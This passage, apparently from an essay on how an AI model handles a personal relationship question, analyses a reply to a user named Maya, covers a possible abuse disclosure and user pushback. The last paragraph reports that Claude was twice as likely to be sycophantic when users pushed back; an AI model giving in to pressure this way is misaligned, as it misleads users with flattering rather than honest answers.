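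The reply gives Maya a reason she can check rather than an assurance that deciding will be good for her. It includes one clear instruction because she asked for instructions, and this one is easy to follow and does little harm if it proves useless.

The last sentence allows for a case not mentioned in OpenAI's rule about boyfriends. If Maya had written that Owen hit her, an assistant that went through the pros and cons of staying would be failing her badly. It should tell her plainly that she is in danger and help her find somewhere safe, while taking care that Owen doesn't find out from her phone. Her account alone is enough to justify this, because wrongly believing her would do much less harm than wrongly doubting her.

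Maya may well write back, "Just pick." Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back, so a real assistant would be most likely to give in here. The assistant should repeat its answer in one sentence and continue with the budget. She can still ask another assistant, and some would probably answer.
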